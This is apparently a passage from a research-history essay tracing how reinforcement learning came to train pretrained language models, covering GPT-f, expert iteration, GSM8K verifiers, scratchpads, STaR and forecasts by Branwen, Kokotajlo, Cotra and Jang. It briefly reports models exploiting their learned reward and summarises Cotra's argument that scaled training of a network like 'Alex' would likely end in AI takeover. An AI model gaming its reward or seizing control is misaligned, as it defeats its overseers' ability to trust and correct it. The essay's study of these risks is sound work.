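This group deserves credit mainly for its work on the source of reward. Its members identified the lack of a reward as the main obstacle to using RL on real work, and developed a practical solution that companies still use. They also found its main weakness when their models learned to exploit it. In the same years, OpenAI was exploring rewards from answers that a machine can check, which later allowed much longer RL runs on mathematics and code.

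These experiments involved almost no learned reasoning. The reward models scored finished responses, and nobody trained the language models to reason at length before answering. WebGPT took many steps, but these were browser commands, and its input at each step included only a short record of its earlier actions.

None of these papers gave a date or a probability. The firmest statement, in the GPT-3 paper, was about the limits of training on prediction alone, not the success of RL. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account of human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) went further by projecting this kind of training forward to much more powerful systems. Christiano and Leike committed years of work to human feedback, which shows that they thought it would matter. But much of their reason was safety, and the method would have been worth developing for that even if RL had never made language models more capable.

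## Experiments with answers a machine can check, 2020 to early 2022

A reward model trained on human choices is reliable only near the examples it was trained on, which limited how long OpenAI could usefully run RLHF. A program that checks proofs does not have this problem, because it accepts a proof if every step follows from the rules and rejects it otherwise, however strange the proof looks. Rewards of this kind contributed more to reasoning models than human ratings did, and OpenAI was already using such checkable rewards to train a pretrained language model in 2020.

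### GPT-f learns from its own proof searches

In September of that year, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a model that writes proofs in Metamath. Metamath is a formal language for mathematics, simple enough that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof. Its main library holds about 38,000 proofs.

GPT-f works backwards from the statement it has to prove. To show that 3 + 2 = 5, it can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it has to supply the third. If it supplies 4 + 1, it then has two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5, so only the first still needs a proof. No mechanical procedure easily finds "4 + 1", and Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model would be good at inventing such terms.

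They pretrained a network of 774 million weights on 260 billion tokens of web text, then on 16 billion tokens of computer code, mathematics papers and answers from a mathematics forum. Next they trained it to imitate individual proof steps from the Metamath library. To prove a new theorem, a search program used the model to generate 32 possible steps towards a goal, discarded the invalid ones and added any new goals to a list. It then moved to the goal whose preceding steps had the highest probability according to the model. Each search could work on up to 128 goals.

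Each search also produced new training data, because it left a record of which goals it had proved and which it had not. Polu and Sutskever retrained the model to write the steps of the successful proofs and to predict whether a given goal was provable. In later searches, this prediction, called a value function, decided which goal to try next. They ran the whole cycle twice and measured the results on about 1,000 theorems that they had kept out of training:

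| Training of the 774-million-weight model | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Metamath proofs only | 31.6% |
| Web text first | 39.6% |
| Web text, then mathematics and code | 42.6% |
| The same, after one round of its own searches | 44.6% |
| The same, after two rounds | 47.2% |

Pretraining added 11 percentage points, and the two rounds of retraining added fewer than five. Most of the gain from retraining came from the value function. When the researchers retrained the model only on its successful proofs, it reached just 43.2%. GPT-f had therefore improved much more at choosing where to search than at writing the steps. With a longer search and more attempts, it proved 56.2% of a separate test set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. The maintainers of Metamath's library accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

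Polu and Sutskever wrote that their result "immediately suggests a strategy for continuous self improvement", which was to keep training on the prover's own proofs. They credited several colleagues, including future OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, with inspiring many of their ideas.

### Expert iteration and its relation to RL

Polu and Sutskever compared their cycle to expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber had named this method and tested it on the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In their version, a fast neural network (the apprentice) learns to imitate the moves of a slow search program (the expert), which then uses the network's suggestions to search better. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much the same way.

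With a language model, the expert can simply be a filter on the model's own work. The model generates attempts, a program keeps those with correct answers, engineers retrain the model on them, and the cycle repeats. Suppose a model has two ways of answering multiplication questions. One time in five it breaks the problem into parts and always gets it right. The rest of the time it guesses, and one guess in eight is right. In 100 attempts, it gets 20 right by breaking the problem into parts and 10 by guessing. The filter keeps those 30, so a model that learns to imitate them will break the problem into parts two times in three.

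| Rounds of retraining | Use of the sound method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

The sound method succeeds eight times as often as guessing, so each round multiplies the odds that the model uses it rather than guessing by eight. But a third of the first training set consists of lucky guesses, and training can't reinforce a method the model never tries.

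Expert iteration looks like imitation, but Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, explain how close it is to the policy-gradient methods of ordinary RL. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the whole attempt. To increase the expected reward, a policy gradient moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R\,\nabla \log p\,\big].$$

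Wrong attempts contribute nothing because $R$ is zero for them. For correct attempts, the expression is the same as the one used to train the model to imitate them. A single small step of imitation on fresh, correct attempts is therefore also a step of RL.

In practice the methods differ because expert iteration takes many training steps on one batch of attempts before generating more. It also learns nothing directly from failures, whereas DeepSeek's algorithm makes wrong answers less likely. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues treat both as forms of RL in *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a study of how to reproduce o1. They consider policy gradients better at using data, and imitation simpler and less memory-intensive. Anthony and colleagues had also called their method reinforcement learning from the start. Expert iteration on language models therefore counts as RL for the purpose of assigning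 credit.

### Verifiers for school mathematics

Proof checkers work only with formal languages, which few people write. Word problems are written in ordinary English, but many have numerical answers that code can check. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used this property in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the model has to work out how many each person gets if 16 people share them equally.

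GPT-3 did badly on such problems even after training on the human-written solutions. Extrapolating from several model sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had, to solve 80% of them. They looked for a way to improve results without making the model that large.

To address this, they trained a second network, the verifier. A lightly trained model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. The verifier learned to predict these labels. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-weight model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-weight model that had only learned to imitate solutions.

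The verifier was a reward model whose labels came from an answer key instead of human opinion, but like other learned rewards, it could give a wrong solution a high score. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined, because a larger pool was more likely to contain such a solution.

Cobbe and colleagues did not use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions. They kept the verifier separate to prevent that model from overfitting, though they noted that combining the two should be possible in principle. They also identified the problem that o1 later addressed, writing that a language model has "no mechanism to correct" its own errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. They discarded bad solutions, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned through RL to detect mistakes and go back. They expected verifiers to work well on harder mathematics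 and made no prediction about other subjects. The people they thanked for feedback included Giambattista Parascandolo, who joined OpenAI that month.

### Scratchpads and a proposal to train them with RL

Cobbe and colleagues had found that their 6-billion-weight model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. A month later, in November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, a study of such written steps done at Google. Writing intermediate results in a "scratchpad" lets a transformer get around its fixed number of computational steps per token, the limit LeCun had described to Fridman.

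To add 29 and 57, for example, their model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Models trained this way on numbers of up to eight digits could solve some sums with nine or ten digits, while models that answered directly failed completely on these. The researchers also trained a model of 137 billion weights to predict what short computer programs would do. When it learned from 374 programs, it did worse with a scratchpad than without one. After they added 17,000 programs that the model had written, it predicted the results correctly for 17.3% of test programs with a scratchpad and 5.1% without.

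In all of these experiments, people or programs supplied the correct steps. In a short paragraph on future work, Nye and colleagues called removing this help "a clear next step". They wrote that a simple method would be RL in which "models would be rewarded for correctly answering questions". They hoped that the skill of using a scratchpad would transfer, so that a model that had learned to add could apply the same procedure to polynomials.

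This is a direct description of how reasoning models learn, published almost three years before o1. In it, a model pretrained on web pages and dialogue is rewarded for correct answers and learns to reason on its own. The description is more explicit than Parascandolo's phrase from March 2021.

Nye and colleagues wanted the reward to be inversely proportional to the length of the scratchpad, so a correct answer after 50 tokens would get four times the reward of one after 200. R1-Zero, by contrast, had no such penalty and learned to write thousands of tokens. Nye and colleagues also didn't suggest in the paragraph that this next step might matter more than the other work in the paper. They did correctly expect the technique to need longer texts than the 512 tokens their models could write.

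### Two working loops in early 2022

Two papers published just after the cut-off for early foresight combined most of these elements. In February, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied GPT-f's method to Lean, a formal language more popular with mathematicians and with much shorter proofs. OpenAI announced the results in *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022).

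Polu and colleagues began with a problem that a Go program avoids by playing against itself. A theorem prover has no opponent at its own level, only a list of statements to prove, and if they are all too hard, it has no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore gave the model statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, so that it could solve the easy ones and train on its solutions before moving to harder ones.

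To test this, they generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and gave the model proofs for 100 easy examples. At the hardest level, repeated searches with an unchanged model never found a proof. Expert iteration proved only six of the 800 inequalities at that level, but the model had no example proofs that hard. The result supports the idea that a long enough run of RL can reach solutions far beyond those a model could find at first.

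On theorems from Lean's own library, the share that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6% over eight rounds. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data. Gains on competition problems were smaller. The model proved 25.9% of a test set in one attempt before expert iteration and 29.6% after it. With 64 attempts, the share rose from 33.6% to 36.6%, so the training also helped the model prove some problems that it had not proved in 64 attempts before. The solved problems included two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them in a much easier form. The researchers said that their models could not link more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning.

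In March, Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, applied a similar loop to reasoning in ordinary language. Their method, STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), needed a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten examples of worked reasoning. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the correct answer. For questions it got wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. If the new reasoning reached that answer, they added it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided.

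They tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion weights:

| Task | Trained to answer directly | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of one to five digits | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 5.8% | 10.7% |

On the everyday questions, STaR nearly matched a 30-times-larger version of GPT-3 that had been trained to answer directly and scored 73.0%. Its mathematics result is less impressive next to that of Cobbe and colleagues. Their 6-billion-weight model scored 5.2% when it answered directly, about as low as GPT-J, but 20.6% when trained to imitate human-written solutions. Producing STaR's reasoning required almost no human labour, but in 2022 the model trained on it did only about half as well at school mathematics.

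STaR also depended heavily on the model's initial ability. GPT-2 was too weak to start improving, even at addition. Some bad reasoning passed the filter on multiple-choice questions with five options, because a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time. A common fault was asserting that the chosen answer had the property in the question without explaining why.

Zelikman and colleagues believed that STaR was the first technique to let a pretrained language model repeatedly use its own abilities to improve itself. GPT-f had trained on its own proofs 18 months earlier, so the claim is fair only for reasoning in ordinary language. The loop has remained in use in both settings. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) used expert iteration to train a prover for Lean. *EpiCaR* (2026) used STaR as its main baseline, but noted that STaR often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer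 is right.

### How far the researchers generalised

Polu and Sutskever made the broadest claim before 2022. They called theorem proving "reasoning-complete" because it very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, and concluded that progress in it would also be progress in reasoning more broadly. This was a reason to study proofs, but it did not imply that a network trained on proofs would become better at law or medicine, or that the same loop would work in subjects without a proof checker. Their plan for continuous self-improvement concerned only the prover.

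In their 2022 paper, Polu and colleagues were more specific and more cautious. They suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might need only a good supply of statements to prove. Beyond mathematics, they mentioned checking that software is correct, which also relies on formal proof. Some readers went further. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* called the work a "path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and hoped it would produce mathematics useful for AI safety "before it becomes general". The commenter assumed that the method would extend beyond mathematics but didn't explain how.

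Zelikman and colleagues came closest to saying that the loop would extend to reasoning in general. They pointed out that the Lean work relied on conditions that many subjects don't meet, including a formal language and a way to check proofs. Their own method required only correct answers. They called it "a very general approach" that could support more sophisticated techniques "across many domains". Writing in March 2022, they still gave no date, no probability and no estimate of how much better such models might become.

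Nye and colleagues therefore have the best claim to foresight among those who published before the cut-off, although it rests on a paragraph about future work rather than a forecast. Ilya Sutskever's case is harder to judge. He had worked on AlphaGo, GPT-3 and both provers, so he knew the main ingredients from experience. The papers show that he thought the combination was worth pursuing, but they don't show how much progress he expected from it.

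### The distance from o1

The clearest difference was scale, although the second stage was not small in every experiment. The Lean team's full run of expert iteration took about 2,000 days of computing time on an A100, a leading AI chip of the time. By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining a network of that size on the same 372 billion tokens would have taken roughly 200 days. The loop used about ten times as much computing power as pretraining, while InstructGPT's RL stage used less than 2% as much as pretraining. But the Lean model had less than a two-hundredth of GPT-3's weights, and even GPT-J was far smaller than GPT-3. The researchers who worked with the largest models, including Cobbe and Nye, did not train them in a loop.

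No one trained a single model on a wide range of tasks, either. The provers worked only on formal mathematics, and Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR separately on each of their three tasks, so these experiments could not have shown much transfer from one subject to another. Noah Goodman, who helped write the STaR paper, was asked about this in a talk a few weeks after o1's release. He answered that the Stanford group had found only weak evidence of transfer, but that "friends up in San Francisco" had tried it with vastly more computing power and it did seem to generalise (Goodman 2024, *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*).

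The reasoning was also short. GPT-f wrote one step at a time, and a separate search program did the planning. The solutions in Cobbe's experiments could not exceed 400 tokens. According to Goodman, language models before o1 hardly ever abandoned a mistaken approach and tried another, probably because people publish their solutions without the failed attempts. Goodman's group later trained a small model on complete searches for solutions to number puzzles, including the mistakes, and it solved far more new puzzles than a model trained only on ideal solutions. Adding STaR improved results a little further, but the gains soon levelled off, which Goodman tentatively attributed to too little exploration.

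No model in these experiments learned from reward to think for longer. STaR's solutions to school problems were usually shorter than the human ones when the lengths differed.

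## Essays and scenarios written in 2020 and 2021

The researchers who ran these experiments seldom wrote down what they expected the method to achieve. The essayist Gwern Branwen noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in December 2020 that almost no researcher would say on the record what much larger language models could do. A few people outside the leading laboratories were more willing to guess. Some of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI and wanted to know what kind of system to prepare for.

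### Gwern Branwen's question

Branwen wrote the essay in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The hypothesis in its title is that simple neural networks become more intelligent as they grow and train on more data with more computing power, even without new ideas. GPT-3 looked like strong evidence for this hypothesis because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen borrowed LeCun's cake analogy, writing that "it looks like the cake layers are finally rising".

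That remark concerns prediction, the layer of the cake LeCun had said nobody knew how to make, and doesn't address how large a role RL would play. Branwen was more definite about how pretrained models would be used. He wrote that the weakness of unsupervised learning had long held back RL and robotics, and that large pretrained models "will be vital components of future DL systems" (DL is deep learning), because engineers could plug them in to supply knowledge of the world, language and reasoning. This forecast puts prediction first, but it doesn't specify that RL would go on to train the pretrained network, since engineers could plug a model into an agent without training it further.

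Branwen comes closest to describing the two-stage path when asking whether GPT-3 will start an arms race in which people soon casually discuss schemes that would have seemed absurd in 2020. The example is a Transformer 100 times the size, trained on 100 times the data, including text, video, photographs and robotics. With some supervised learning added, it would be "the backbone" of an RL agent that learns and plans while working on thousands of tasks at once, "such as coding".

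Branwen describes all three layers of LeCun's cake in the order companies now use, and training on thousands of tasks would involve far more RL than anyone had tried on a language model. Other details differ from the models companies built. The agent would resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to predict how a game would unfold and searched through possible moves before choosing one, whereas o1 reasons in words. The Transformer would be "bidirectional", filling gaps using the text on both sides, while GPT-3 only reads forwards. Branwen also doesn't say where the rewards for thousands of tasks would come from.

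In October 2025 Branwen added an answer in square brackets, "Roughly, yes." That is fair if "roughly" allows for differences in the planning method. But Branwen had only asked whether people would soon be discussing such schemes, and had not predicted that the schemes would work. The question shows that Branwen took the idea seriously when few people did, but not how likely Branwen thought it was.

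The date of the wording also needs checking, because Branwen revises old essays, and this one now mentions work from 2022 and links to a scenario from 2025. The text around the question seems to date from late 2020, since one sentence gives the number of days from GPT-3 to 26 October. The question is probably as old, but only a copy archived at the time can confirm its exact words.

Branwen wrote much more about a rival path, in which prediction alone is enough. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then grammar, and each step reduces its average error by less than the last. The remaining errors are in rare passages that require understanding, such as one that depends on knowing whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze. A model would therefore have to understand text to predict all of it as well as a person could. Branwen had once found this argument logically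 sound but unconvincing, and changed position because GPT-3 kept improving in line with the trend.

A footnote even gives this path a date. OpenAI's experiments suggested that prediction error $L$ falls with training compute $C$, in petaflop/s-days, as

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}.$$

GPT-3's training compute of 3,640 petaflop/s-days gives an error of 1.73. Branwen guessed that people make about half that error, or 0.86. Solving for $C$ at that error gives about $8 \times 10^9$ petaflop/s-days, 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest training runs doubled in size every 3.4 months, one would reach that level in 2027. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and said most people expected the trend to break down soon. Still, Branwen gave a calculation and a year for the prediction-only path but not for the RL agent.

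Branwen saw RL as more than a final refinement. The essay cites AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as evidence that scale helps RL too, and describes OpenAI as betting on simple RL algorithms applied to large, simple networks that "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities". Meta-learning means getting better at learning new tasks. But that description fits OpenAI Five, which had no pretraining on human data, at least as well as it fits a reasoning model.

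### The follow-up of May 2022

Branwen returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which came after the cut-off for early foresight but more than two years before o1. This time Branwen made forecasts for the next two years. The main hope for agents was a successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm. Branwen thought "Gato2" should be able to write code, hold conversations, generate images, and fill in web forms and spreadsheets. RL agents might then go "overnight" from the most awkward part of the field to general-purpose products that users could adapt to their own tasks.

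This is a good description of what agents do in 2026, but Branwen expected a different training method. Developers would follow Decision Transformer, which turns RL into a form of sequence prediction. In one example, Gato2 would write the code that connects it to a new task, and its training data would then contain the English description, the code and the resulting reward in a single sequence, so the model would learn to predict the reward along with the rest. Branwen warned that there might be no Gato2. According to a note added later, DeepMind dropped this research after ChatGPT, when Google told it to concentrate on a competing language model.

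A shorter passage comes closer to describing reasoning models. Branwen observed striking gains from "inner monologue", in which a model writes out its thoughts, and from training a model on its own outputs. Branwen then asked whether GPT-3 could invent hard questions, answer each one many times, and train on the answers that most attempts agreed on. If seven attempts in ten gave 42, the model would train on those seven. The scheme is close to STaR but uses agreement instead of an answer key, so it would also reinforce any mistake the model makes most of the time. Branwen also asked, in brackets, whether the scheme might produce "an autonomous self-improving GPT-3".

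Branwen included mathematics in a list of possible surprises, suggesting that language models, inner monologues, search and more compute might together bring theorem proving close to a sudden improvement. The paragraph begins tentatively, with "Perhaps math?"

The page links to an outside evaluation from 4 October 2024, three weeks after o1's release and too soon to judge forecasts about agents. In later notes, Branwen marked the result of the Gato2 forecast as "Unknown" and wrote that the most important error was expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

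### Five machines and a trillion times more compute

In March 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who worked with the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and asked what engineers could have built by the end of 2020. In this scenario, a single project could use $10^{35}$ calculations, compared with about $10^{23}$ for GPT-3. He sketched five designs, two of which combine learning from text with learning from success.

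OmegaStar is a hypothetical version of AlphaStar, ten million times larger. It plays the 30,000 games sold on the online store Steam, spending as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft. To use more of the available compute, it also reads the whole internet while predicting the next word, and chats with billions of people to keep them engaged. The scenario includes both next-word prediction and large-scale reinforcement learning, but it gets their order wrong by making games the foundation and text an addition.

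Amp(GPT-7) puts prediction first:

1. Engineers pretrain a Transformer with $10^{17}$ weights on the world's text, audio and video.
2. The public writes a library of useful prompts for it, such as one that breaks a vague question into concrete ones. Engineers then fine-tune the model to use the library and add to it.
3. They link many calls to the model into a "bureaucracy". Some calls divide up a task, others do the parts, and others combine the results. The system also leaves notes for its future self.
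4. They run 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, breed from the best performers, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

Kokotajlo assumed six calculations per weight for each call, so the last step costs

$$6 \times 10^{17} \times 10^{8} \times 50{,}000 \times 50{,}000 = 1.5 \times 10^{35}.$$

That is several times what Kokotajlo allowed for pretraining, whereas in InstructGPT pretraining was the larger stage. However, his second stage uses artificial evolution to select among whole systems, rather than RL to train the network's weights. He also does not say which tasks the systems would compete on.

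He gave a 90% probability that this much compute would have led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That probability covers all five designs and any others that engineers might think of, so it measures his confidence in compute rather than in any one way of using it. The remaining three designs involved evolving intelligent creatures in a virtual world, improving machines through vast numbers of engineering simulations, and simulating a human brain. None of these three needs a pretrained language model.

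A reviewer on the forum LessWrong objected that the examples describe how much compute each design would use but not what it would produce. The reviewer also asked why nobody had tried a small Amp, which would have fit within GPT-3's compute budget with, for example, 1,600 bureaucracies, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls per run. Kokotajlo replied that he had lacked space to argue for each design and was wary of arguing in public that sketches of such powerful systems would work. This may explain the omission, but the essay gives no reason to prefer pretraining followed by selection to the other four designs.

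### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in advance

Five months later, on 6 August, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a single, detailed history of the next five years. He wrote an account of 2022 first, then wrote each later year taking the earlier ones as given.

| Year | Training in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies fine-tune large models to answer questions and chat | OpenAI released InstructGPT and then ChatGPT |
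| 2023 | Models keep growing, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars | Training costs passed $100 million |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves but wander into nonsense, even after fine-tuning | o1 learned through RL to reason at length |
| 2025 | Engineers use RL to train a system built around a pretrained model | Companies used RL to train models on mathematics, code and web research |
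| 2026 | The same method, applied to more games, produces useful assistants | Agents do office work and write software |

The entry for 2025 is the clearest description in any of these texts of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Engineers take "a giant pre-trained multimodal transformer", make it part of a bureaucracy of neural networks, and "fine-tune the whole system via RL" to play Diplomacy. This board game suits the method because players must negotiate in conversation, and winning can serve as the reward. By 2026 companies have extended the training to more games, and assistants that combine a language model's knowledge with a game-playing program's ability to pursue goals are finally doing valuable work.

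Kokotajlo's predictions about reasoning were less accurate. He imagined a model that thinks by writing notes to itself, but predicted that it would disappoint in 2024, the year o1 appeared. His next entry was closer. It describes a shift from building bigger models to "making them run longer" before they answer, and training them to do this well. However, he was imagining a system with many parts, whereas o1 was a single model that learned to think for longer.

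In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the scenario with the journalist Clara Collier. He was pleased with his forecast of agents but called the idea of training them on games "totally wrong" (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). Companies had instead built practice tasks from mathematics, coding and web research. A program did learn to play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the scenario, but Kokotajlo found it less general than he had expected, and agents came from other work.

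This error mainly affects the source of reward. The engineers in the scenario never have to work out how to score useful work, because they rely on skill at games carrying over to errands and office tasks. Real developers relied less on transfer. They trained models on tasks closer to the work they wanted done, and they had to build rewards for those tasks.

Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had "basically called" the moves from predicting text to generating it, then to chain of thought, and then to agents. The 2021 scenario supports his claim about chatbots and agents, though he admits to some luck with the exact years. He slightly overstates his success on chain of thought, since the scenario includes the technique but describes it as disappointing. This is a mild case of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff and Beyth measured, and readers can detect it only because he published the original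 scenario.

### What the published scores cover

The most systematic grading of the scenario, Jonny Spicer's *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and stops just before the passages on RL. By the yearly figures, 19 predictions were entirely correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition and occasional web searches. The claims about technology were more accurate than those about society, and Spicer thought the scenario underestimated what AI would be able to do.

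These are impressive results for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, and they are evidence of Kokotajlo's general judgement. They do not show whether he foresaw RL on pretrained models, because that part of the story begins in 2025. Some of the correct predictions also needed little foresight, such as the one for 2022 that "the hype is building".

The essayist Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, was more enthusiastic. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed exceptions, including the date of the Diplomacy result and a predicted flood of AI propaganda that never came. Because Alexander was a collaborator, his praise is weaker evidence than even a quick count of correct predictions.

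Kokotajlo said that he fully expected events to "diverge quickly" from the story. He also wrote that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible, and he challenged anyone who later mocked its errors to produce a better one that they had written in 2021. These remarks don't give a probability, but *What 2026 looks like* is the only one of the texts from 2020 and 2021 that assigns RL on a pretrained model to a particular year.

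### Drawing out ability, or simply asking for it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also wanted more RL on pretrained models, but her aim was to learn how to get a model's best work on tasks where success is hard to define. In March 2021 she pointed out that GPT-3 had absorbed so much about illness and treatment that it could probably give better medical advice than strangers on Reddit, but that it tended to write like them instead. She urged researchers to choose tasks like this one. She doubted that imitation would be enough and thought RL from human feedback would probably be necessary.

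One of her proposed experiments places a model between two groups of people, such as economists and people who know very little economics. The economists first train it to answer questions about economics. The other group then tries to train the original model to the same standard, perhaps using other models to explain terms and summarise research. Comparing the two versions shows how close the second group came. If the method worked, people might be able to supervise systems that know more than any person does.

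Cotra had the stages in the right order and was clear about the reward, but her rules left out most of what later made RL powerful. She excluded tasks that a simple automatic measure could score, because researchers would learn little from them about supervising AI, and she did not count making models larger as part of the work. She wanted RL to bring out ability that pretraining had already created. She was also recommending a research programme rather than predicting what companies would do. Her prediction came in 2022, when *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described training one network on many hard tasks at once, an approach she called human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT).

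Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, hoped to get some of the benefits of RL by other means. In *Just Ask for Generalization* (October 2021), Jang started from the success of pretraining on internet-scale data and argued that large, diverse datasets matter more than clever design. Jang concluded that it may be easier to get a network to generalise to the behaviour a developer wants than to optimise for that behaviour directly.

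Jang restated the idea in December 2021 in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, using the example of a robot learning from a thousand recordings of clumsy attempts to pick up a cup. An RL algorithm has a built-in procedure for finding better behaviour in such records. Jang suggested that a network with enough varied experience might acquire that ability through generalisation, so that a developer could just ask for a good attempt. Language models might supply the generalisation even for robots. Jang was committed enough to this principle to use it in day-to-day design decisions, but it was an alternative to the two-stage path, and the companies that built reasoning models kept an explicit RL stage.

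### Scores on the six tests, and the rival paths

| Text | Prediction, then RL | Broad human text | Large-scale RL | Reward named | Learned reasoning | Commitment | Rival paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | no | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2021 | in one design | yes | partly | no | partly | no | 4 |
| Cotra, March 2021 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | none |
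| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | none |
| Jang, 2021 | no | yes | no | no | no | no | 1, preferred |
| Branwen, 2022 | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | 1, preferred |

The last column counts other routes to powerful AI that the author took seriously in the same text. For Branwen in 2020, these are prediction alone and RL on large networks without pretraining. The count makes that essay look better than it should, since the essay spends pages arguing for prediction alone and only one sentence on an agent built on a pretrained model. Kokotajlo's two texts show why this count matters. In March, one of his five designs had the right order of stages, but with that many designs he was very likely to include it. By August he had dropped the alternatives and written a five-year scenario around one route.

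Kokotajlo drew on the work of both Branwen and Cotra. For OmegaStar, he used an estimate he credited to Branwen, that a Transformer would need about $10^{30}$ calculations to predict text as well as people do. That matches Branwen's footnote, since 2.2 million times GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ calculations is about $7 \times 10^{29}$. He also based the scenario's falling training costs on Cotra's forecasts, and he wrote the March essay to argue that her dates for transformative AI were too late. The agreement among Branwen, Cotra and Kokotajlo that pretrained models would be central is therefore weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would have been.

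## Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account of human feedback on diverse tasks

In March 2021 Cotra recommended RL from human feedback as a way to draw out what a pretrained model already knew. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on 18 July 2022, described how a company might use it to build an automated scientist. This was the fullest early description of pretraining followed by large-scale RL. It came four months after the InstructGPT paper, too late to count as early foresight, but more than two years before o1.

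Cotra called the method human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. A company trains one powerful network on many hard tasks at once, such as writing software, writing novels and forecasting, using RL "on human feedback and other metrics of performance". She spends most of the post arguing that if a company scaled this up with only basic safety measures, it would probably cause an AI takeover.

### How a company would train Alex

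Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that wants a single network, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a desk. Alex would look things up, answer email, run design software, write code and train other AI models. It sees an image of a computer screen and responds with a keystroke or a mouse movement. Magma trains it in three stages:

1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video.
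2. It learns to imitate what a person would do after seeing the same sequence of screens. The examples might come from screen recordings and keystroke logs on employees' laptops. By the end of this stage, Alex uses a computer roughly as a person would and no longer presses keys at random.
3. It learns by RL on tasks from many fields, which the engineers choose so that its skills will carry over to new problems.

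The third stage consists of episodes. At each step of an episode Alex sees the screen, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. From step $t$ to the last step $T$, training increases the discounted sum

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k},$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Cotra gave no value for $\gamma$, but the choice matters for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its value. For a reward a million steps away to keep even 37%, $\gamma$ has to be 0.999999.

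Cotra was unusually specific about where the rewards would come from:

| Task | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Olympiad-level mathematics | an answer that people judge close to correct, and a quick one |
| Chess, poker, StarCraft and other games | a high score or a win, and play that experts find sensible |
| Software | efficient code, few bugs found by compilers or reviewers, good style |
| Questions on many subjects | answers that people judge truthful and helpful |
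| Business advice | ideas that sound promising and that work when people try them |

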